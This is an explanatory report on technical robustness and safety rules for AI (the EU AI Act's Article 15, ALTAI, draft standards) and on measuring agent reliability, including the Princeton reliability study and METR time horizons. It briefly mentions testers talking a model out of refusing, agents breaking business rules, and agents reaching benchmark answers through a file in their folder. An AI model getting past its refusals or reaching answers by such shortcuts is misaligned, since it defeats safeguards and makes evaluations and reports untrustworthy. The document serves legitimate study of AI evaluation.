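# Technical robustness and safety requirements for deployed AI: predictable behaviour, cybersecurity testing and risk monitoring

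## What the requirements ask for, and of whom

Technical robustness and safety is the requirement that an AI system work reliably and as intended, keep working when conditions change or someone attacks it, and do as little harm as possible when it fails. The phrase comes from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the European Commission set up in 2018 with 52 members from universities, industry and civil society. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (April 2019) lists it second among seven requirements, which also include human oversight, privacy and transparency. In July 2020 the group turned the seven requirements into a questionnaire, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, that organisations can use to assess their own systems.

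Neither document is legally binding. The European Parliament and Council adopted the EU's AI Act in 2024 to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 15 of the Act will make much of the expert group's second requirement binding, but it does not yet apply.

### Who has to do what

The Act distinguishes the AI model, which is the trained network, from the AI system, which is the model plus the software, tools, instructions and safeguards through which people use it. The same model can be part of both a hospital's triage tool and a shop's chatbot, and testing the model alone does not show how either will behave.

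Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system (or has someone else develop it) and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system in its own work. If a hospital buys a tool that predicts sepsis, the vendor is the provider and the hospital is the deployer.

The detailed requirements cover only high-risk systems, and a system can qualify as high-risk in two ways. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices, and AI that serves as a safety component in a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if that law already requires an outside assessment of the product. An airline's AI customer-service agent normally fits neither description, so Article 15 places no duty on its provider.

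General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and which other firms build into their products, have separate rules. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that harm from them could spread across the EU market. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, and secure the model against theft.

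### The expert group's questions

The 2019 guidelines divided the requirement into four parts: resilience to attack and security, fall-back plan and general safety, accuracy, and reliability and reproducibility. ALTAI keeps four parts but moves the fall-back plan from safety to reliability. A fall-back plan sets out whether a person takes over, simple rules take over, or the system stops when the system fails or its output is too uncertain. The move is sensible because how often anyone needs the plan depends on how reliable the system is.

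On security, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks organisations to consider how an attacker could get at the system, whether it has a cybersecurity certificate, and how long it will receive security updates. The group covers penetration testing in one line: "Did you red-team/pentest the system?" The glossary defines a penetration test as an authorised simulated attack on a computer system, meant to reveal both strengths and weaknesses. The group does not specify who should do the testing, with what access, for how long, or what result would count as a pass.

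Under the questions on general safety, an organisation should also define "risks, risk metrics and risk levels" for each specific use, and measure and assess those risks continuously, including after launch. It should grade the possible consequences of a fault by how critical they are, consider a duplicate or parallel system that can take over, and have a way to tell when the system has changed enough to need a new review.

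The group warns in a footnote that accuracy is only one metric and may be the wrong one. For example, suppose 10 patients in 1,000 have a disease. A tool that never raises an alarm is right about the other 990, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses every sick patient.

The remaining questions, on reliability, are whether the organisation has tested its fall-back plans for errors "of whatever origin", whether somebody has the authority to trigger those plans, and whether there is a procedure for handling outputs with a low confidence score.

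One weakness of ALTAI as a self-assessment tool is that almost every question takes a yes or no answer, and a yes can mean a month of work by specialists or an afternoon's work. The group does not guarantee that a system that has gone through the list meets the seven requirements.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The main requirement is in paragraph 1. Providers must design and develop a high-risk system so that it achieves an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Because the requirement covers the whole lifecycle, good results on the day of sale are not enough if performance later declines. This is one reason a separate article requires providers to monitor their systems after sale.

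Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, together with metrology and benchmarking bodies. It places no new duty on providers and does not give them a measurement method.

The provider must declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use (paragraph 3). Article 13, on transparency, extends this duty to the robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested. A buyer can therefore hold the provider to a stated figure, but comparing providers is harder because each may have chosen a different metric.

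Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside it or in its surroundings, particularly where it interacts with people or other systems. The Act suggests backup and fail-safe plans, among other means. The paragraph also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs shape the data it later learns from. For example, a lending tool that keeps learning from repayment records has repayment data only for people it granted loans, so if it wrongly refuses a group, it gets no repayment data from that group to correct the mistake. The provider must eliminate such loops or reduce them as far as possible, but only in systems that go on learning after sale. The expert group had asked more broadly whether a system's operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training, which can also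 happen with a model that has stopped learning.

Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate (the word again), providers need measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the training data;
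- model poisoning, where the tampering is in ready-made components that go into training;
- adversarial examples or model evasion, meaning inputs that someone has designed to make the model err;
- confidentiality attacks, which extract training data, model parameters or hidden instructions;
- model flaws, which are weaknesses in the design rather than attacks.

Article 15 does not mention penetration tests. It also does not mention prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, although this is among the most obvious threats to systems built on language models. Both appear in the technical standards.

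### When the duties begin

Under the original timetable, providers of Annex III systems had to comply from 2 August 2026, and providers of AI in products under Annex I from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The legislators' main reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities that are to supervise the rules were behind schedule.

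Two further provisions limit the duties. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date may keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 may therefore be exempt from Article 15 for years, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The European Parliament and Council also told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where existing product law protects people at least as well as the Act, so that that law can apply in place of individual requirements, including Article 15.

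### How standards give "appropriate" a content

In EU product law, the statute usually states the goal, and technical standards describe ways of reaching it. In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standardisation organisations, for such standards. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas for them, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate items. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a finished standard, it becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect. A provider that follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it complies with the matching articles unless someone shows otherwise. Providers may prove compliance in another way, but then they have to make the case themselves. A system that satisfies the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on products with digital elements, also counts as satisfying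 the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15.

A standard cannot set one accuracy figure for every AI system. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, published in 2024 by the European Commission's research centre, the JRC, therefore argues that standards should tell providers how to choose metrics and thresholds, how to measure reliably, and what evidence to keep, so that the choice is "demonstrably appropriate". Standards must contain requirements as well as guidance, because a document that only makes recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity. The JRC also found that existing international standards tended to protect the aims of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act protects the people affected by the system.

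Progress has been slow, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced a shortcut to speed up the work. Normally a draft goes through an enquiry, in which national bodies comment and vote, and then a formal vote. Now no formal vote is needed after a positive enquiry, and comments are held for the next version. The first edition may therefore contain faults that reviewers have already spotted.

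By September 2026, one of the relevant standards had been published. CEN and CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* announces EN 18286:2026, on quality management, as the first standard in support of the Act. The standard concerns Article 17, which covers how a provider organises and documents its work, and it sets no level of accuracy or security. CEN and CENELEC call it a harmonised standard, but their announcement doesn't mention a citation in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity depends on that citation.

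The cybersecurity draft is prEN 18282, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*. It entered enquiry on 7 May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. The draft sets out measures for each of the five items in Article 15(5), under the same five verbs that the Act uses, from "prevent" to "control". It adds a clause on threats to generative models and defines prompt injection. Testing, which the expert group covered in a one-line question, has a chapter on resistance to poisoning, adversarial testing (including what to assume about the attacker's knowledge), confidentiality, red-teaming and acceptance criteria. The measures are not guaranteed to protect against every attack, and a provider that cannot reasonably use a given technique may substitute another if it justifies this in its technical documentation.

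CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (prEN 18228, 2026) has been in enquiry since May 2026. It treats risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The provider identifies hazards, estimates the risks, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, repeating these steps throughout the system's life.

Logging also has a draft standard, CEN and CENELEC's prEN 18229-1, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 1: Logging*. It has been in enquiry since 28 May 2026, with publication planned for May 2027. Systems must be able to record events automatically so that providers can trace dangerous situations and deployers can monitor how the system operates. How much a system records depends on the harm it might do. If the harm would be irreversible, the provider must keep the logs long enough for someone to identify the harm and trace its cause.

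Standards are less settled for accuracy and robustness, the two properties for which providers most need a method. Portail Qualité, the Luxembourg government's standards portal, lists prEN 18281 as under development, but this draft covers only accuracy in computer vision. The portal also lists two other parts of the framework that contains the logging draft. They cover transparency and human oversight, and neither addresses accuracy or robustness in general.

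### The American framework, and three slippery words

In the United States, the main reference is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. NIST groups the work under four functions: govern (assign responsibility), map (understand the use and its context), measure, and manage. Under "measure", organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable before they deploy it, document where its performance stops generalising, and evaluate its safety and security regularly. NIST explicitly declines to prescribe how much risk is tolerable, which makes the framework more like the EU's rules than its voluntary status suggests. The two differ in enforcement. Once the dates above have passed, an authority in the EU can fine a provider that ignores the requirements or take its system off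 the market.

The documents also use the same words differently. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, is the international standard for AI terminology.

| Term | ISO/IEC 22989 | NIST framework | ALTAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Consistent intended behaviour and results | Performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions | Behaving as expected, even on inputs the system has never met |
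| Robustness | Keeping up the level of performance under any circumstances | Keeping up the level of performance under a variety of circumstances | Technical robustness suited to the context, plus due regard for the social setting |
| Predictability | Letting people make reliable assumptions about the output | No separate definition | No separate definition |

NIST's version of reliability is easy to turn into a test, because a tester can fix the period and conditions and count the failures. The expert group's version already covers much of robustness, because it includes novel inputs. A tester can at least list the circumstances in a "variety", but no finite set of tests could show that a system performs "under any circumstances".

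Predictability is the least well covered. The Digital Omnibus lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, but Article 15 does not mention predictability. Providers have to address it indirectly, through consistent performance and declared accuracy. These are poor substitutes, because a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks meets a declared accuracy of 90% even if no one can tell beforehand which tasks it will fail. For measurement, it helps to split reliability into four properties: whether the system gives the same outcome on a repeated task (consistency), whether it copes with changed conditions (robustness), whether its failures can be foreseen (predictability), and how bad those failures are.

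### Who decides what is appropriate

An obvious objection to Article 15 is that it lets providers judge their own systems. The risk management draft supports this objection, since providers must establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". The company that profits from selling a system therefore decides how much risk in it is acceptable. For most Annex III uses, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, because outside assessment bodies currently have a role there only for biometric systems.

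The usual answer, that the right threshold depends on the use, is sound but incomplete. A sepsis alarm that misses one case in ten may be unacceptable, while a false alarm takes up only a few minutes of a nurse's time. When a tool flags job applicants as unqualified, a false alarm harms the applicant. A single threshold for both tools would be too lax for one or unreasonable for the other, so the JRC doubts that standards can prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system.

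But this rules out only a single number for all uses, not a number for sepsis alarms. The JRC itself expects some standards to add requirements for particular sectors or types of system, and these could include thresholds for single uses. Until such standards exist, "appropriate" in effect requires the seller to choose a threshold, give reasons for it and keep the evidence. This duty has some value because an authority can later ask for the file and reject the reasons, but it is much weaker than a limit set by someone other than the seller.

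### Two questions under one name

"Cybersecurity testing" can mean testing whether someone can attack the AI system or whether someone can use it to attack others. Article 15(5), the expert group's line on penetration tests and the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, all concern attacks on the system. prEN 18282 defines its subject as resilience against malicious third parties who exploit the system's vulnerabilities, and does not cover the use of the system to attack others.

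The Act covers offensive cyber capabilities, such as discovering and exploiting weaknesses in software, in its rules on general-purpose models. Its recitals count these capabilities among the systemic risks, and the model's provider must evaluate them. Neither the hospital that deploys a sepsis tool nor the vendor that built it has this duty.

A system's resistance to attack is separate from its ability to attack others. The sepsis tool may be easy to fool but useless for breaking into anything, while a leading general-purpose model may be well defended and still capable of breaking into other systems. Testers check resistance by attacking the system, and they check its ability to attack by giving it a target, often a simulated network known as a cyber range, and measuring how far it gets. If a model can break into networks but its safeguards make it refuse, its harmlessness depends on that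 refusal. A tester who talks the model out of refusing has found a weakness in the system and also made its ability to attack others available.

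## Measuring whether a system performs consistently

Article 15 requires providers to build high-risk systems that perform consistently, but the figure they must declare is accuracy. Accuracy is an average over many tasks, so two systems with the same accuracy can behave very differently.

Suppose system A succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while system B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Both are 90% accurate. If eight customers send the same request, the chance that A serves all eight correctly is 0.9^8, or 0.43. For B the chance, averaged over all requests, is still 0.90, because B either succeeds for all eight customers or fails for all eight.

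Researchers call this quantity pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on a task in all of k attempts. The more familiar pass@k is the probability that it succeeds in at least one. Measured by pass@8, A is almost perfect and B still scores 0.90, so their ranking reverses. pass@k suits work where someone can check every attempt and keep a good one, such as code that comes with tests. For a refund desk, where every attempt affects a customer's refund, pass^k is the relevant measure.

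Outcome consistency measures the same difference without having to choose k. A task with success rate p scores (2p−1)², and the system's score is the mean over tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. System A therefore scores (0.8)² = 0.64, and system B scores 1. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1−p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p−1)².

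B is not necessarily the better system to own. If A's errors are independent, a deployer can run it three times and take the majority answer, which raises accuracy from 90% to 97% at three times the price. Voting doesn't improve B's accuracy. But once the deployer has found the tasks B fails, it can send them to a person, which it can't do for A because A's errors aren't tied to particular tasks. Voting also requires comparing the answers before the system acts on them, so it doesn't work if the system issues a refund as soon as it reaches an answer.

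Both measures need repeated runs, and too few runs make a system look more consistent than it is. If a system passes a task half the time, five runs can never show a success rate of exactly one half, so the expected score is 0.2 rather than 0. System A would score about 0.71 on average in a five-run test, not 0.64. For pass^k, a tester needs at least k runs of each task.

### Why the same input gives different results

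A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how readily the software picks less likely tokens, and at temperature zero it always takes the most likely one. This removes the randomness of the draw but makes the model worse at brainstorming, and some models are more accurate at a higher temperature. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often don't let the user change the setting.

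A model can answer the same request differently even at temperature zero. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported sending the same request for text about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at this setting. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said Feynman was born in Queens, New York, and eight said New York City.

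Rounding can cause a language model to give different outputs for the same prompt. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds down, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch determines how the chip splits up its sums. One user's result therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. The difference is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally likely, it can change which one ranks first, and everything after that point can differ.

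Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that the order of addition no longer depends on the batch, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that took 26 seconds on standard software took 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved one. Only whoever runs the server can make this change, so a hospital that uses a model through a vendor's interface can't make it itself.

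Identical output for identical input is also a narrow form of consistency. A fully deterministic system scores perfectly on this measure even if it answers "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" differently. Repeating the same test on such a system reveals nothing new, so testers have to vary the inputs.

### Twelve measures, fifteen models

The most detailed measurements come from a group at Princeton University. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with several steps. They took their four dimensions from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, where engineers had long distinguished reliability from average performance, and defined twelve metrics. The table gives each metric's range across the fifteen agents, averaged over two benchmarks, from the group's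 public dashboard, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*.

| Dimension | Metric | How the tester computes it | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Mean of (2p−1)² over tasks | 0.55–0.87 |
| | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference in how often two runs use each type of action | 0.77–0.90 |
| | Order of actions | 1 minus the share of edits needed to turn one run's sequence of actions into another's | 0.58–0.78 |
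| | Resources | Falls as cost, time and number of calls vary more between runs | 0.68–0.81 |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with injected faults, divided by normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| | Environment | The same ratio, with reformatted data and tools | 0.82–1.00 |
| | Prompt | The same ratio, with paraphrased instructions | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
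| | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
| | Brier score | 1 minus the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| | Harm | 1 minus the average severity of the worst violation, where there was one | 0.39–0.88 |

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The oldest was Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024), and the most recent were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026). One benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service. The agent talks to a customer, looks things up in a database, and changes or cancels bookings under the airline's rules. The agent succeeds only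 if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26.

Each agent did every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. To test prompt robustness, the testers had another model, GPT-4o, write five paraphrases of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences. To test environment robustness, they renamed data fields and changed date formats. They also made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2, mostly through timeouts, server errors and rate limits. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the record of the run for broken rules.

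### What the agents scored

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of progress in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Three models show the pattern. The τ-bench figures below come from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, and the GAIA figures come from Princeton's GAIA *Benchmark* page.

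| | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Order of actions | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
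| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Outcome consistency should always be read alongside accuracy. Claude 3 Haiku answered only about one in eight GAIA questions correctly, yet its outcome consistency of 0.84 tied for the highest of the fifteen models because it nearly always failed. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on GAIA nearly doubled while outcome consistency barely changed.

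These scores are still well above what random failure would produce. If GPT-5.5 had a 79.5% chance of passing each τ-bench task, like system A, its expected score in a five-run test would be about 0.48. It scored 0.83, so most of its failures occur on particular tasks, as system B's do. On GAIA, random failure would give 0.25, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.60, about halfway between the two patterns. A deployer can expect such an agent to fail some tasks consistently and to pass or fail others by chance.

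The agents chose similar types of action from run to run but varied the order, which Rabanser and colleagues call a "what but not when" pattern. This makes auditing harder even when the result is right. Costs also varied, more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and the group suggests this is because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

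Some of the variation comes from the test environment rather than the agent. In τ-bench, another language model plays the customer and may phrase things differently each time, and agents tested on GAIA browse the live web, which can change between runs. A deployed agent faces the same kinds of variation, so the scores are realistic, but they don't measure the model's consistency alone.

**Robustness.** Paraphrasing reduced agents' accuracy more than injected faults did. On GAIA, the least robust agent kept only 66% of its normal accuracy when the wording changed, while with injected faults every agent except GPT-5.2 kept at least 95%. Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive. They think paraphrasing does less damage on τ-bench because it allows few valid actions, so a slight misreading matters little, whereas on GAIA a misreading can lead an agent to start the wrong web search and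 spoil every later step.

The result on faults deserves less trust. In the group's published code outline, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, so all three fail about one time in ten. If the real code works the same way, a fault rate of 0.2 means that only about 2% of calls ended in an error that the agent had to deal with. Near-perfect scores under these mild conditions don't show much about how an agent would handle a real outage.

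**Predictability.** Newer models are much better calibrated, meaning their stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Discrimination, which measures how well that confidence separates likely successes from likely failures, has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA. Random guessing would score 0.5 on discrimination, and no agent exceeded 0.75 when averaged over both benchmarks. An agent's stated confidence can therefore match its overall success rate of about 80% while giving little indication of which tasks it will fail.

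**Safety** here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how bad the worst breach is. On τ-bench, the rules included checking a customer's identity and charging the right amount, and the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule in 64% of tasks, while GPT-5.5 did so in 6%, about the same as GPT-5.2.

Rabanser and colleagues calculate the total score as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. If an agent behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe in the remaining 1%, its average would barely fall. Instead, they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint.

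But the group's own safety score has the same problem on a smaller scale. It multiplies the frequency of violations by their average severity and subtracts the result from 1. GPT-5.5's violation frequency of 6% and average severity of 0.6 give a score of 0.96, which looks reassuring. But a severity of 0.6 is above medium on the group's scale, which counts a low-severity violation as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. The group nevertheless describes most violations as low to moderate. The scale is also lenient, because GPT-4o's instructions class the exposure of personal data as "high" but the conversion to weights changes that to "medium". A deployer would learn more from looking at frequency and severity separately, and most from a list of the worst violations.

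### How far to trust the headline

The group acknowledges that two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work and that it tested each with a single scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools. Another scaffold might produce a different profile. A language model judged the safety violations, and such judges make mistakes. Running at temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

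The measurements have also needed correction. In an early version of the study, a mistake in the formula for outcome consistency gave a score of zero to every task whose five runs did not all agree. A task with four successes out of five now scores 0.36. *New Paper*, an article by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan on that early version, gives the range of 30% to 75% from before the correction. The Princeton group also found that agents could reach the answers to GAIA through a file in the agent's folder and through online copies of the benchmark. It blocked both routes before the final tests. It also fixed faults that made agents look worse than they were, such as a missing piece of software that made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet fail.

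The claim that reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on the scale. Averaged over both benchmarks, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80% across the fifteen agents, while the total reliability score ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. But the least accurate agent already scores 0.69, which leaves little room for improvement, because an agent that nearly always fails is consistent and has little accuracy to lose when conditions change. The gap to a perfect reliability score shrinks from 0.31 to 0.13, which is a smaller drop than the fall in errors but not a small one. The evidence for stagnation is stronger in individual metrics, especially outcome consistency and discrimination on GAIA.

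Rabanser and colleagues also doubt that the trend will continue in a straight line, which would bring agents to 100% reliability in three years. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, though they admit this is a guess.

Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two models with the same accuracy can fail differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which the deployer can identify and exclude, while the other fails on different tasks each time. One objection is that a model that is always right is also always consistent, but Rabanser and colleagues reply that this holds only at perfect accuracy, which current models are far from reaching on realistic tasks.

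The reply is right, though accuracy and consistency are less independent than the group suggests. An agent with 95% accuracy cannot have an outcome consistency below 0.81, so consistency must eventually rise as accuracy improves. Rabanser and colleagues say that high-stakes autonomous work needs 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before the remaining inconsistency stops mattering. Even at 99.9%, an agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once in its next 1,000 requests.

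Not every use needs a highly consistent system. A programmer who reviews each suggestion from a coding assistant catches many of its errors, so an inconsistent assistant is an annoyance. A customer-service agent that issues refunds by itself has no such reviewer. The group therefore wants more autonomous agents to meet higher reliability requirements. It suggests that organisations set minimum scores before an agent moves from a trial to real use, but doesn't propose what those scores should be.

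### How much testing a claim needs

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent trials is (1−p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. A vendor therefore needs about 300 trials without a failure to support a claim that its system fails less than once in 100 tasks, and about 3,000 to support a claim of less than once in 1,000. If one trial fails, the second claim requires about 4,700 trials.

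By this rule, agent benchmarks are very small. An agent that solved all 26 checked τ-bench tasks could still have a true failure rate of 11%. Solving all 165 GAIA questions would lower that bound to about 1.8%. Running each task five times doesn't give five times as much evidence, because runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together. For system B, 3,000 runs of a task it handles well would show nothing about the tasks it handles badly.

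The calculation also assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of what the system will meet in use. This is often the weaker assumption. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and documented evidence. An agent that can open any web page and take any instruction has no fixed range of conditions to sample from. When the provider changes the model, the prompt or a tool, earlier test results no longer describe the deployed system, so a provider that updates its agent monthly would have to repeat the affected tests each month.

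Pan and colleagues would also count some correct answers as failures, such as when an agent reaches the right result by inventing a source or taking an action it had no permission for. But an agent that hands a case to a person because it lacks the information has behaved reliably. The same 3,000 runs can therefore produce two failure rates, depending on which definition the vendor chose.

Other industries demand far lower rates. In aviation, the target for catastrophic failures is less than one in a billion flight hours. IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. At the strictest, SIL 4, a system that runs continuously may have fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, which is ten times as lenient as the aviation target. For a system that rarely has to act, such as an emergency shutdown, the limit is one dangerous failure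 in 10,000 demands. (Rabanser and colleagues give the SIL 4 limit as 1 in 100,000, but that is the lower end of the permitted band.)

These figures count only dangerous or catastrophic failures, so comparing them with an agent's accuracy would be unfair. The nearest equivalent is the agent's rate of severe violations. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in about 6% of its τ-bench tasks, but 26 tasks are far too few to estimate how often severe violations occur.

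Testing alone could not establish the industrial targets either. Showing that a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands takes 30,000 demands without a failure. The aviation target would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years for a single aircraft flying continuously. To show that a system meets such a target, engineers instead estimate how often each component fails, add independent backups, require flight-critical software to behave deterministically, and specify the conditions under which all this holds. Independent backups help because two independent checks that each miss one error in 1,000 will together miss one in a million.

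Multiplying the failure rates of a system and its backup gives the chance that both fail only if their failures are independent. Agents built on language models don't yet allow this calculation, because two copies of one model are not independent. Pan and colleagues report experiments in which agents based on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates greatly underestimates how often both fail. A check by ordinary software, such as a rule that no refund may exceed the ticket price, is a better backup because there is no reason to expect it to fail on the same cases.

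### One model, two success rates

Whether a model is judged good enough can depend on the success rate required. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how long a task can be before a model fails too often. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the time people took. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts success 80% of the time.

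METR first put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The model can do about half a day's work if the user accepts one failure in two, but only about half an hour's if the user accepts one in five. The choice of success rate also affects how fast progress looks. METR had reported horizons of 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, released three months earlier, so the 50% horizon had roughly doubled while the 80% horizon had grown by two minutes.

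That comparison covers only two models. Over a longer period, the 80% horizon has also risen quickly, doubling every 4.2 months according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026). The stricter standard therefore mostly delays when a model qualifies for a given task. At that doubling rate, a tenfold gap between the two horizons amounts to a delay of about 14 months.

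METR reports large uncertainties for all these numbers. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to over 20, and METR attributed the high upper end to a shortage of long tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) used a larger set of tasks and raised the estimate to 320 minutes. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave only a lower bound of 16 hours in May 2026, because it considers measurements above that length unreliable with its current tasks. The horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long a model can safely run unattended.

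Deployers of autonomous systems would want higher success rates than either horizon measures. A 99% horizon would depend on a handful of failures among the easiest tasks, so a few faulty tasks would be enough to distort it. METR's curve also averages over tasks of similar length, so an 80% horizon of 27 minutes could equally describe a model that fails one time in five on every task of that length or one that always fails on the same fifth of them.

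## Knowing when a system will fail, and what it does then

A deployer can send a system's likely failures to a person only if there is a way to identify them in time. The High-Level Expert Group on AI asks about a procedure for handling low-confidence outputs, which helps only if those outputs are more likely to be failures.

### Three ways to score confidence

Suppose systems C and D each get 80 of 100 cases right. C assigns 80% confidence to every answer. D assigns 95% to 80 answers, of which 76 are right, and 20% to the other 20, of which 4 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, because at each confidence level the share of right answers equals the stated confidence.

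Discrimination, or AUROC, is the share of success–failure pairs in which the success has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half. C scores 0.5, the same as guessing, because all its pairs tie. D has 80 × 20 = 1,600 pairs. The success had the higher confidence in 1,216 of them and tied in 368, so D scores (1,216 + 184)/1,600, or 0.875.

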